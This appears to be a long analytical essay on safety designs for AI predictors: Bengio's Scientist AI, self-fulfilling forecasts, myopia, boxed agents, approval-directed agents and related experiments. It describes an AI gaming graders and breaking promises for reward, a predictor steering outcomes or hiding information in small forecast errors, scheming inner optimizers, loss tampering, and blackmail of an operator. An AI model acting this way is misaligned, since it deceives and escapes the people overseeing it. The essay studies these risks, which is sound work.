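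A system's earlier outputs return most slowly through training. When developers prepare a new version, they collect recent text and outcomes, some of which the old version influenced. Bengio and colleagues allow this in their 2026 design, but each training run must use a fixed dataset, and later events can enter only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later run. The information may take months or years to return, and it reaches a successor instead of the network that made the forecasts. Training data changes the successor's parameters and can affect every answer it gives, whereas a quoted forecast affects only the answers to queries that contain it. Because developers choose the data, they can notice the old version's influence, but only if they can tell which outcomes its forecasts helped to cause.

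Removing every trace of past queries would also weaken the 2026 design's guardrail, a check that withholds a forecast if releasing it would raise the estimated chance of some specified harm by too much. Bengio and colleagues let this check use a history of past queries, and they note that many releases, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a large effect. A guardrail without any history couldn't keep count of them. A careful operator may therefore restore some of the memory that the predictor's designers removed.

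### How much freedom a probability leaves

A hidden agent would also need some choice about what to output to make use of a return path. It has no choice if each query has one correct answer and the predictor always gives it. Bengio and colleagues consider having a single correct answer critical, because if several answers were equally correct, a hidden process could pick whichever suited it. The number that drifts towards 10 does not meet this condition, and neither does any bank with more than one fixed point.

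Most forecasts influence nothing and do have a single correct answer, but a real predictor only approximates it. Take an event with a true chance of 50%. An honest report has an expected log loss of 0.6931 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Reporting 51% instead adds only about 0.0002 nats. For a small error, with p as the report and q as the true probability, the extra loss is roughly

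(p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)).

The penalty grows with the square of the error, so reporting 60% when the truth is 50% adds about 0.02 nats, a hundred times as much as a one-point error. The penalty is larger for errors near 0% or 100%. Reporting 2% when the truth is 1% adds about 0.003 nats, some 16 times the penalty for a one-point error at 50%.

Small errors are also hard to find by checking results. A developer would need about 10,000 comparable forecasts to distinguish 50% from 51% at the usual threshold of two standard errors, and most countries have far fewer banks than that.

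A difference of one percentage point rarely matters, but it can when forecasts feed into later forecasts. Suppose that each morning the predictor treats yesterday's figure as the one depositors are reacting to. At the bank near the tipping point, a first report of 50% leads to forecasts that move towards 99%, while a first report of 47% leads to forecasts that move towards 5%. Either report is slightly wrong on the first day, which adds about 0.0008 nats to the predictor's loss. A predictor that preferred one outcome could therefore bring it about with almost no added loss, but only for a bank that was already close to the tipping point.

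Small amounts of freedom also add up over many queries. If one-point errors go unnoticed, a predictor facing a 50% event can report 49%, 50% or 51%, and that choice can carry about 1.6 bits of information. Over 1,000 such forecasts, the total is nearly 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. This is an upper limit on what errors of that size could carry, not evidence that a predictor would use them this way. Operators can lower the limit by publishing forecasts in coarser steps. Rounding to the nearest 5 points turns all three reports into 50%, though a one-point error in a forecast near 52.5% could still change the published figure from 50% to 55% or the reverse.

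### Questions with impossible premises

Some questions leave the answer completely open. The probability of Y given X is defined as

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

Suppose a user asks how likely a bank is to fail next year, given that it closed for good in 2019 and took new deposits in 2024. A conditional probability is the probability that the premise and the outcome both hold, divided by the probability of the premise. Both are zero here because the premise contradicts itself, so any answer satisfies the definition. A related rule in logic, the principle of explosion, states that a contradiction implies every statement. Training can't favour 1% over 99% because the premise never holds, so there are no cases on which to score either answer.

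Any user would notice a contradiction that obvious, but in a 40-page scenario about interest rates and deposits, a user might miss that two assumptions are incompatible and read the answer as a forecast about a real bank. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden process could use such freedom to choose answers that influence events, including self-fulfilling answers.

Very unlikely premises cause a milder form of the same problem. If a premise occurs in one training case in a million, an answer that is 2 nats worse in that case raises the average loss by 0.000002 nats. That is a hundredth of the increase from being one percentage point off on every 50% forecast, so training does little to correct the error. Under the 2025 proposal, a guardrail would reject any query whose premise is impossible, and also those whose premise falls below some small probability, especially if harm could result.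 It could pass difficult cases to a person.

That threshold would be hard to set. A question that describes a bank in 20 independent details, each true of half of all banks, is sensible even though its premise has a probability of about one in a million. The guardrail also needs an estimate of the premise's probability, and if the same predictor supplies that estimate, the predictor's errors carry over into the check. Even a question meant as a precaution, such as one that assumes nobody will see the answer, can cause problems if the assumption contradicts the training data.

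### Memory and motive

A return path makes it possible for a system to pursue a plan over many queries, but it doesn't cause the system to have one. The predictor drove the number to 10 because its rule favoured 10. A predictor that always reported 50% would have read the same input and been just as accurate, without steering the number.

*The Resource Frame*, an essay Eric Drexler revised in January 2026, argues for keeping knowledge and motive apart. Many copies of a deployed system can share updates based on their combined experience. Drexler thinks this gives continuity of knowledge without a continuing self driven to preserve itself. He accepts that goal-directed behaviour can arise in other ways, including reinforcement learning, imitation of the people in the training text, and systems designed to maintain goals.

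Imitation matters most for text predictors. Suppose a user asks a model to plan the takeover of a rival bank, and retrieval later returns the half-finished plan to the same model. Asked to continue the document, the model will probably write the next step, because documents that contain the early steps of a plan usually contain later ones. The goal came from the user and the document preserved the plan, but the model has still advanced the takeover, and somebody who saw only its outputs might think that an agent had resumed its own project. Editing the document would help to distinguish a text predictor from an agent with its own goal. If the plan now aimed at a friendly merger, a text predictor would continue that version, whereas an agent pursuing the takeover would tend to return to it.

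On each query, a hidden agent with an elaborate plan would need to recognise the traces of its earlier outputs, work out how far the plan had progressed, and find a report that helped without losing much accuracy. It would also depend on later instances doing the same, and could communicate with them only through its outputs. Bengio and colleagues expect limited computing power to discourage this, since the extra work would make other predictions less precise. That seems reasonable for a complicated plan, but a rule like "report high below 10 and low above it" takes almost no computation. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) argue in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* that language models can carry information between separate sessions through their own outputs, but acknowledge that current models do not do so unprompted.

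### Agents built by repeated querying

An agent is easy to build around a predictor, even one with no hidden agent inside it. A short program could ask the predictor what a skilled bank manager would do next, carry out the answer, add the result to a log, and ask again. The predictor would be stateless and would honestly forecast a person's behaviour, while the program would supply the memory, the ability to act and the instruction to keep going. The combination is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would act differently if its actions had different effects. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same way to turn their predictor into an agent, which is to feed outputs and new observations back into the next query. They want to avoid this wherever the system is supposed to be non-agentic.

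Without imitating anyone, the program could list possible actions, get from the predictor the chance that each would keep the bank open for two years, and take the action with the highest figure. Suppose the predictor gives 90% for cutting dividends, 93% for raising new capital and 96% for hiding bad loans from the supervisor. Even if all three forecasts are correct, the program hides the loans, because its author designed it to select only for survival. Bengio and colleagues warn that the dangers of reward-seeking systems can return once users ask for plans of action. Choosing highly rated plans can resemble maximizing a reward, and when a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules, this favors plans that exploit loopholes in them.

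A program that compares many actions also magnifies the predictor's small errors. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a 50% chance of success, and the forecasts are independently off by typically about one percentage point. The highest forecast will be around 53%, and the program will pick that action only because its forecast was too high. With more candidates or larger errors, the program's choice depends more on the predictor's mistakes.

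A person can take the program's place. A bank treasurer who follows every prediction of what a successful treasurer would do creates the same feedback loop. Unlike the program, the treasurer can refuse, but this safeguard weakens as agreement becomes routine. Drexler recommends dividing the work so that AI systems draft alternative plans, people compare them and choose, and other systems carry out tasks with limited authority while still others monitor the results. People still make the decision, but this is slower than letting the program run.

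*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post critical of the proposal, argues that developers who forbid their AI to explore will fall behind competitors who allow it, because science goes best when a system actively seeks out information and observation alone often can't distinguish a cause from a correlation. A commenter replied that a predictor can make a lot of progress with simple assumptions, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly.

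Bengio and colleagues want their system to help with experiments, and their plan creates a loop. A generator proposes experiments according to how much they should reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct, people run or simulate them, and the results become part of the data for the next round. The whole cycle therefore has the objective of learning. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a system might find ways to tamper with the sources of its information, so they would exclude tampering from the scope of each experiment and have a guardrail screen the proposals.

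A loop of this kind is easier to find than a hidden agent because it consists of code and instructions that people can read. Bengio and colleagues (2026) rely on this when they put any agency the system needs into an outer program with explicit rules that people can audit. But their safety argument covers only the predictor, and they leave the safety of agentic programs built on it to future work. Even a proof that the predictor had no goals would not apply to the program that hid the bad loans.

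The forum post also objects that a predictor might recommend an agent to someone who never meant to build one. If asked how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building an AI agent to find the cure. A system that outputs only a probability can't write such a plan, but a user or a program could still arrive at it by asking which of many plans is likeliest to work. The predictor needs no motive to recommend an agent, because if an agent really is the most promising route to a cure, the accurate answer is to build one. By Carlsmith's standard, a system that writes out a plan without any objective of its own isn't acting as an agent. But a user who follows the plan will still have built an agent, and its goals may be unsafe even if the predictor was honest.

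A guardrail could use a second instance of the predictor to estimate how much harm the plan might cause, but that instance would have to assess a machine that doesn't exist yet from a few lines of description. The guardrail also couldn't simply reject every plan that involves an agent, because Bengio and colleagues hope to use the Scientist AI to find out whether and how anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely.

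## What myopia rules out and what it permits

Many safety proposals rely on myopia to stop a system from trading accuracy now for influence later. But researchers use "myopic" to describe three things. A myopic objective counts only the present score. A myopic training process credits each output only with its own score. Myopic reasoning doesn't look ahead.

A system's training, objective or reasoning can be myopic without the other two being myopic. Suppose developers train a network to predict bank failures using its total score over a year, and its forecasts can't affect later questions. The network then gets the best total by doing well on each question separately, so it may end up optimizing only today's score. If today's question is whether a bank will fail within two years, the network still has to reason about the next two years. Such a network would have a myopic objective even though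 its training and reasoning are not myopic.

A network scored on one question at a time might still develop long-term aims and plan for them. In the essay *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski warns that an inner optimizer could give short-sighted answers in training while holding less short-sighted values. Ordinary training may or may not tend to produce such a network. Conversely, a chess network that proposes moves instantly may not look ahead at all, even though its training rewarded it for winning whole games.

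In reinforcement learning, developers often set how much later rewards count with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The system then maximizes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about 35% as much. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger call an agent of that kind time-limited myopic in *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021). They illustrate it with a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A time-limited myopic agent should press it every time, and from the second episode on it gets −9 per episode. An agent that never pressed the button would get 0.

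### Ignoring a route of influence

Demski's notion of partial agency is broader than myopia. If a system's behaviour is q and others expect p, its payoff is U(q, p), because its behaviour matters directly and others' expectations affect how they treat it. When those expectations are accurate, p equals q. A full agent would therefore look for the q that maximises U(q, q), whereas a partial agent improves q while treating p as fixed, even though p will change to match q.

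Game theorists make the same assumption when they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 point and the second loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 10 points. If both swerve, neither gains or loses any. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each goes straight 10% of the time and loses 0.1 points on average. But if the other driver knows your strategy and responds to it, you can gain 1 point every time by always going straight, because the other driver will swerve.

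A stop-gradient works the same way, because it makes training treat the public's reaction to a forecast as fixed. Demski finds the same pattern in ordinary belief. Changing either a belief or the world can narrow the gap between them, but we want a forecaster to change only the belief. With desires, we usually do the opposite and try to change the world to fit them.

A system can ignore the future without ignoring a route by which it influences the world, and vice versa. A small investor with a 30-year plan who takes market prices as given plans far ahead but ignores the effect of his own trades on prices. A trader who spreads a false rumour to raise a price and sells an hour later uses his influence on the market, even if he ignores everything after the sale. Likewise, a forecaster that optimises only today's score can still choose whichever self-fulfilling forecast scores best.

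Wei Dai gave a more extreme example in a comment on Demski's essay. A network trained on one question at a time might acquire the goal of lowering the number in the computer's memory that records its loss. It would answer well until it found an output that exploited a flaw in the computer to overwrite that number. Another commenter thought this very unlikely, because such a goal requires a detailed model of the computer and training tends to favour simpler goals. Demski accepted that the concepts differ and that myopia may be the weaker condition. Demski also counts respecting an off switch as partial agency, but suspects that the concept is too crude.

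A stricter proposal from 2019 counts a goal as myopic only if it is about the system's own output. An AI adviser to a bank could aim for the bank to survive, to receive high ratings, or to write the advice an experienced treasurer would write. The first goal is about the world. The second is about what the system receives, and it could lead the system to gather resources to secure a supply of high ratings. Only the third goal, matching the treasurer's advice, is myopic under this proposal.

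This definition needs a further restriction, because any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs. A system with the goal of making a bank fail could value each forecast by how likely it was to cause the failure. The proposal therefore requires that the value of an output not depend on its consequences. Some self-fulfilling prophecies are still possible, because an event can have several fixed points, which are forecasts that would be accurate if issued.

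### From myopia to safety

The argument that myopia makes a system safe has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous agency requires a system to seek effects beyond the episode.
2. A myopic system gives those effects no weight.
3. So a myopic system will not seek them.

The first premise depends on how long an episode lasts. If today's forecast changes tomorrow's event, and that event determines the forecast's score, the influence falls inside the episode. A two-year forecast about a bank may not be scored until the two years are up, which leaves time for a bank run, a rescue or a change in the law. A system that optimizes only for that score could therefore have an incentive to influence any of these events.

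Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action whose outcomes training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. If a model's training signal depends on what happens over the next month, its incentivized episode is about a month long, even if the developers call each question a separate episode.

The second premise is true only if the system itself has a myopic objective, and myopic training doesn't guarantee one. Even a myopic objective can be the wrong one. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button, and that any sequence of actions fits some myopic objective. They don't expect such contrived goals to matter much in practice, but their point implies that knowing a system is myopic rules out very little unless we also know its objective.

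The conclusion can also fail when both premises hold. Suppose the agent at the button knows that its predecessor faced the same choice and reasoned the same way. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, so it gets 0. An agent that cares only about this episode may therefore refrain, which also benefits its successor. Philosophers call this reasoning superrationality.

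Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose that pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and that an agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it expects to lose more than the 1 point it would gain. Similarly, a system that can't tell training from deployment might give deceptive answers in case it is already in deployment.

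Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would never cooperate with its copies and would always believe it knew who and when it was. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, meets several of their requirements. But an agent using it would sometimes do better by rewriting itself to use a different theory, so it might not stay myopic. These problems arise only in a system that already reasons about its own copies or its place in time, so they matter more for very capable systems than for a simple forecaster.

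A myopic system gives later effects no weight, so it doesn't try to avoid harmful ones. If the answer that scores best today would cause damage next year, that damage gives the system no reason to reject it.

### Making the episode end at a door

One way to support the first premise is to give the episode a physical boundary. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a boxed agent that chooses its outputs to maximize reward in the current episode. Its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

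The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the rewards for the episode are final. Gaining power outside therefore can't increase those rewards. But this removes the incentive to seek that power only if the agent believes it. The agent learns about the world from experience, and it might conclude that its reward is the number the computer's memory finally holds, not the one the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything the agent has seen. If it believed the first, it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changed the stored number.

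Cohen and colleagues try to make the agent favour the right theory. It plans with whichever model of the world it considers most probable. Before it has any evidence, it gives each model a probability that includes the factor

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model can use during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. With β at one half, ten extra cells make a model 1,024 times less probable. Memory use between episodes costs nothing. A model can therefore treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens and work out what happened there afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

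The safety proof depends mainly on two assumptions:

- **Prior support:** the true world is among the models that the agent considers.
- **Space requirements:** any sufficiently accurate model in which the reward depends on the agent's outside influence needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model without that dependence.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues prove separately that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over some episodes to show it what to do. The mentor takes over less often as the agent has less to learn.

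Nobody could build this agent as described, because to satisfy the first assumption it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The safety result also doesn't establish when the agent becomes harmless. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That seems plausible, but they don't prove it.

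Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) offer some evidence for the second assumption in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They looked at neural networks that had succeeded at ten simulated control tasks, and used the width of the widest layer as a rough measure of memory. For tasks whose state took two to four numbers to describe, the smallest successful networks had widths of 8 to 24. For two tasks that took 24 numbers, the widths were 400 and 1,600. This supports the idea that larger environments need more memory, but the fourfold difference between the last two tasks shows that other factors matter too. As a closer test, Cohen and colleagues suggest adding an outside world to an environment and checking whether an accurate model then needs more memory.

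An agent with no ambitions outside the room may still give bad advice, because it earns reward for convincing the operator and a wrong answer can be convincing. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in a later episode for the best case against its own proposal. They also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They argue that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This assumes the operator recognizes the threat and is still able to do nothing.

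The sealed room doesn't suit a predictor whose score depends on real events, since nobody can know before the operator leaves whether, for example, a bank will fail. Cohen and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent tries to make the operator a better forecaster. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of an event and estimates its probability. The agent uses its own prediction of whether the event will happen to choose text that maximizes the expected log score of the operator's estimate.

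The agent learns what happened in earlier cases from a log, and its designers make it treat future entries as independent of its actions. It therefore has no reason to rig events. This makes it a partial agent in Demski's sense, because it ignores one route of influence. It still needs the room, because, as Cohen and colleagues note, outside the room it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

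### When the scorer looks ahead

If an operator rates advice by where they expect it to lead years from now, a system that seeks only a high rating on its next answer will still take steps towards a distant result.

Approval-directed agents are designed to work this way. The agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after careful thought, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Supporters think this is safer than giving a system a goal, because a system with a slightly wrong goal might hide the mistake and resist correction, whereas a careless overseer would probably just get a careless assistant. The drawback is that the agent takes only actions the overseer can recognize as good, so in chess it would play the moves its overseer liked even when it knew better ones.

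Critics object that scoring one step at a time doesn't prevent long-term plans. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Define a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

A far-sighted agent that maximizes the discounted total of R will then choose the same actions as a myopic agent that maximizes M.

Suppose an overseer wants a bank to take over a rival, and gives approval scores of 0.81 to buying a small stake, 0.9 to winning a board seat and 1 to completing the takeover. With γ at 0.9, the rewards for the three steps are 0, 0 and 1. A far-sighted agent and the myopic agent would both end up taking over the rival, but the far-sighted agent would buy the stake for the sake of the takeover, while the myopic agent would buy it because the overseer approves.

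The algebra holds only if the agent can't influence its own feedback. If tampering with a computer three steps away would raise its score, a far-sighted agent might head for that computer, but a myopic one would have no reason to until tampering was its next available step. Supporters also point out that the overseer sees each step before approving it. In one well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points. A person rating each move would have disapproved. If an agent proposed to seize power to meet its target, an overseer could reject that step.

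That works if the overseer can recognize a bad step. An overseer who approves whatever seems likely to increase profits may also approve gaining control over regulators, if each step looks harmless and the profits look real. Some supporters reply that many separate judgments would all have to favour a dangerous plan, but those judgments aren't independent when the same overseer makes them all by the same standard.

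Manipulation can also affect approval before the agent has carried out its plan. Xu and Hubinger discuss an example from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in which an agent plans to write a novel containing propaganda in favour of AI. Reading the planned propaganda before rating the agent's work may persuade the overseer to give a higher rating, but not reading it will make the rating less accurate. An overseer who rejects everything that is hard to judge will be left with an agent that can take only simple steps with obvious benefits.

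It's also hard to predict the value of a step. A manager could rate an agent's email more accurately after seeing the reply, but the agent could then earn approval by influencing the reply or the manager's later opinion. Each rating would still apply to a single step, so the training would look myopic, but the agent would again have an incentive to shape what happened after that step. Rating each step before its results are known, as the training method MONA does, avoids this incentive but requires an overseer who can foresee the results. Supporters hope to meet this requirement by giving human overseers AI assistance that keeps them more capable than the agent.

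Training a system to imitate someone removes the need to rate the consequences of its answers. If training scores a system only on how closely its answer matches what a particular treasurer would write, an answer doesn't score higher for manipulating anyone. But the treasurer may have a ten-year plan, and a good imitation would include the plan's next step.

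## Whether myopic training produces a myopic system

Developers can't directly choose what a trained predictor will pursue, only how to train it. Myopic training scores the predictor on one forecast at a time, in the hope that it will never learn to make today's forecast less accurate to make tomorrow's easier. Demski's essay *Partial Agency* gives a reason to expect this from ordinary gradient training.

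### Why gradients discourage manipulation

Suppose a predictor forecasts each morning whether a particular bank will close that day. Today's bank is small, and tomorrow's is larger. An honest forecast has an expected log loss of 0.60 today and 0.69 tomorrow, when the loss is higher because the larger bank has a nearly even chance of closing. If the predictor exaggerates the danger to the small bank, it starts a panic that makes the larger bank almost certain to close. The exaggeration raises today's expected loss by 0.1 and lowers tomorrow's by 0.5.

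Training then goes as follows:

1. This evening, the update weakens whatever produced the exaggeration, because it raised the loss by 0.1.
2. Tomorrow evening, the update strengthens whatever recognized the panic and forecast that the larger bank would close.
3. The saving of 0.5 never reaches the parameters behind the exaggeration, because the calculation takes tomorrow's question as given and ignores how it arose.

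So training penalises the exaggeration by 0.1 every time and never rewards it. Reinforcement learning over a whole episode would credit today's action with tomorrow's gain, which is why Demski thinks it can coordinate behaviour across time, while supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) can't.

There is an exception when the same parameters happen to produce both the manipulation and the good forecast that follows. For example, one parameter might make every forecast more extreme. An extreme forecast today causes the panic, and an extreme forecast tomorrow scores well because the closure is nearly certain, so tomorrow's update strengthens the parameter that caused the panic. Demski considers this link fragile. If other parts of the network learn to make extreme forecasts only during a panic, they score just as well then without scoring badly at other times, and they gradually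 replace it.

Demski makes the same argument about learning without gradients. Suppose a system averages the forecasts of two hypotheses, weighted by how well each has predicted so far. One, the manipulative hypothesis, exaggerates and starts with 90% of the weight. The other does not exaggerate, and forecasts just as well once a panic has begun. Each exaggeration lowers the manipulative hypothesis's score by 0.1 nats relative to the other's, so its odds, which start at 9 to 1, shrink by about 10% each time. After 22 rounds the two have about equal weight. As its weight falls, the manipulative hypothesis has less influence on the published forecast, until it can no longer start a panic.

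### When selection compares whole runs

The honest hypothesis wins because it faces the same questions as the manipulator, so it benefits when manipulation makes those questions easier, without manipulating anything itself. It would lose if each predictor faced only the consequences of its own forecasts.

| Predictor | Loss today | Loss tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
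| Honest, in its own world | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.29 |
| Honest, sharing the manipulator's world | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

A developer who ran the two predictors in separate markets and compared their totals would prefer the manipulator, whose total would be better by 0.4. A commenter on Demski's essay suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which keep and mutate the best-performing networks, might favour such long-run gains. Demski doubted that the effect would last, since later mutations could remove the behaviour, and the commenter eventually withdrew the argument.

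In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a related process on very small learners. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. They built two "unit tests" to find out when incentives stay hidden. These are environments so simple that a learner able to act on the incentive almost certainly would.

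In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the other number fully predictable at the next step.

In the reinforcement learning test, an agent with a discount factor of zero plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

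| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. A myopic agent should still defect, so cooperation counts as failing the test.

Plain gradient learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, this procedure replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The individual learners were as myopic as before, and they were scored only on the last step of each interval, yet large populations often failed. Failure was more common with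 larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually far-sighted learner, and with shorter intervals, which give the procedure more chances to copy that learner.

Selection over longer stretches of time can't be the whole explanation, because populations failed even when the procedure made copies after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection is also affected by a correlation between an agent's current behaviour and its situation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so it starts from a better position. If one agent in a group of cooperators switches to defection, it earns ½ while the others earn 0, and the procedure copies it. But one step later it earns −½, less than the cooperators.

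They checked the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. An agent that sticks to one action for a while mostly gets 0 for cooperating and −½ for defecting, which can hide the immediate advantage of defecting. The Q-learning result depended on starting the agent with an invented memory of defecting after a defection and a first state that counted as cooperation. Without these, every agent learned to defect.

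Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so a learner that makes the next step easier benefits whichever learner arrives next rather than itself. Swapping brought behaviour in both tests close to that of the plain learners, and no Q-learning agent ended up mostly cooperating. However, in populations of ten with copying at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

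Swapping didn't help in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. Each recommender was a small network that predicted which article each user would click. Showing an article raised that type of user's interest in the topic, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but they also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed interests more overall. Above 60% accuracy, they had caused more change than equally accurate recommenders trained without it, but below 60% they had caused less. The simulation's rules made some change inevitable, so the experiment shows only that selecting among recommenders can increase it.

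These learners were tiny by today's standards, and none of them planned. The experiments still show that a myopic score, or a discount factor of zero, is not enough to make the whole training process myopic, because that process also includes whatever selects among the trained systems.

### Myopic answers from a system with other aims

The gradient argument treats a network as a collection of behaviors that training strengthens or weakens one by one, so it works less well if the network contains an inner optimizer. If a single planning mechanism produces both the manipulation and the later forecast, the update on that forecast strengthens the mechanism that planned the manipulation. Simpler parts of the network can't easily benefit from the manipulation without contributing to it, because they lack the information needed to exploit the plan. And if an inner optimizer gave only myopic answers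 during training, its loss would match an honest predictor's whatever its objective, so the loss would not favor the honest predictor.

It's less clear that gradient training would produce such a network. A scheming predictor would probably start out clumsy and sometimes mistake training for deployment. Each mistake would raise its loss, and the resulting update would weaken the scheming. It also seems easier to learn not to plan manipulation than to learn to plan and conceal it. But a network that began to scheme only after it could reliably recognize training would avoid these penalties.

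Wei Dai's predictor that aims to lower its recorded loss would be an inner optimizer. Evan Hubinger replied that training would favour simpler goals, and he compared it to evolution. Evolution selected animals for spreading their DNA, but it gave them an aversion to pain, which they can have without understanding genetics. Hubinger thought a recorded loss was more like DNA than like pain. He found tampering more plausible from a deceptive system that performs well in training to serve some other goal.

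Wei Dai answered that on varied enough data, a simple substitute goal would score worse than aiming at the recorded loss, so further training might eventually produce that more complicated goal. Another commenter thought a goal could drift even after training ended. A predictor that aims at accurate answers might learn that a certain memory cell always agrees with them, and start aiming at the cell's contents instead. If training continued and some recorded answers were wrong, the cell would match the training signal better than the true answers would.

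*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about a more ordinary version of this goal, satisfying whatever grades the output. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A model that seeks a good grade and a model that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are swapped.

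They then gave the models coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Late in the run, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

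This makes Wei Dai's worry more plausible than it looked in 2019, at least for models trained by reinforcement learning. Hubinger's point about simplicity may still be right, since a language model has been trained on a lot of text about tests and graders and so already has a concept of what a grader wants, while a memory cell is a much stranger target. But Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values a good grade for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model that breaks a promise to get a good grade on its current task may also still be completely myopic.

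### Language models that compute ahead

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it predicts the next token, and it also produces internal activity that it can draw on at later positions. Training adds up the losses at all positions. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and θᵢ stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position i, the full gradient is the sum of

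∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

over every pair with j equal to or later than i. The terms in which j is later than i adjust the computation at one position to help with a later one. Ordinary training therefore rewards preparation.

This is different from the manipulation in the bank example. While a model learns to predict existing text, its prediction at one position can't change the tokens that follow, because they are already written. Preparation uses computing capacity, so it may make the present prediction slightly worse. But the model gains nothing by reporting a worse probability than the best one it has worked out.

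In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to measure how much language models prepare for later tokens. A model might compute something useless for the present token because it will help later, which they call pre-caching. Or the computation that helps with the present token might also happen to help later, which they call breadcrumbs. To tell the two apart, they trained some models without the gradient terms that reward preparation. These myopic models could still read their earlier internal activity, but training never shaped that activity for later use.

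Wu and colleagues first designed a task that requires pre-caching. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually has only to repeat the current one. Occasionally it must instead apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results, which is far easier if it has already computed the function for each number as it arrived. Even when the sum came up only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the stored values were never used, ordinary training taught the model to store them. That model's error was 0.096. The myopic model's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

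The difference was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 124 million parameters:

| Model | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

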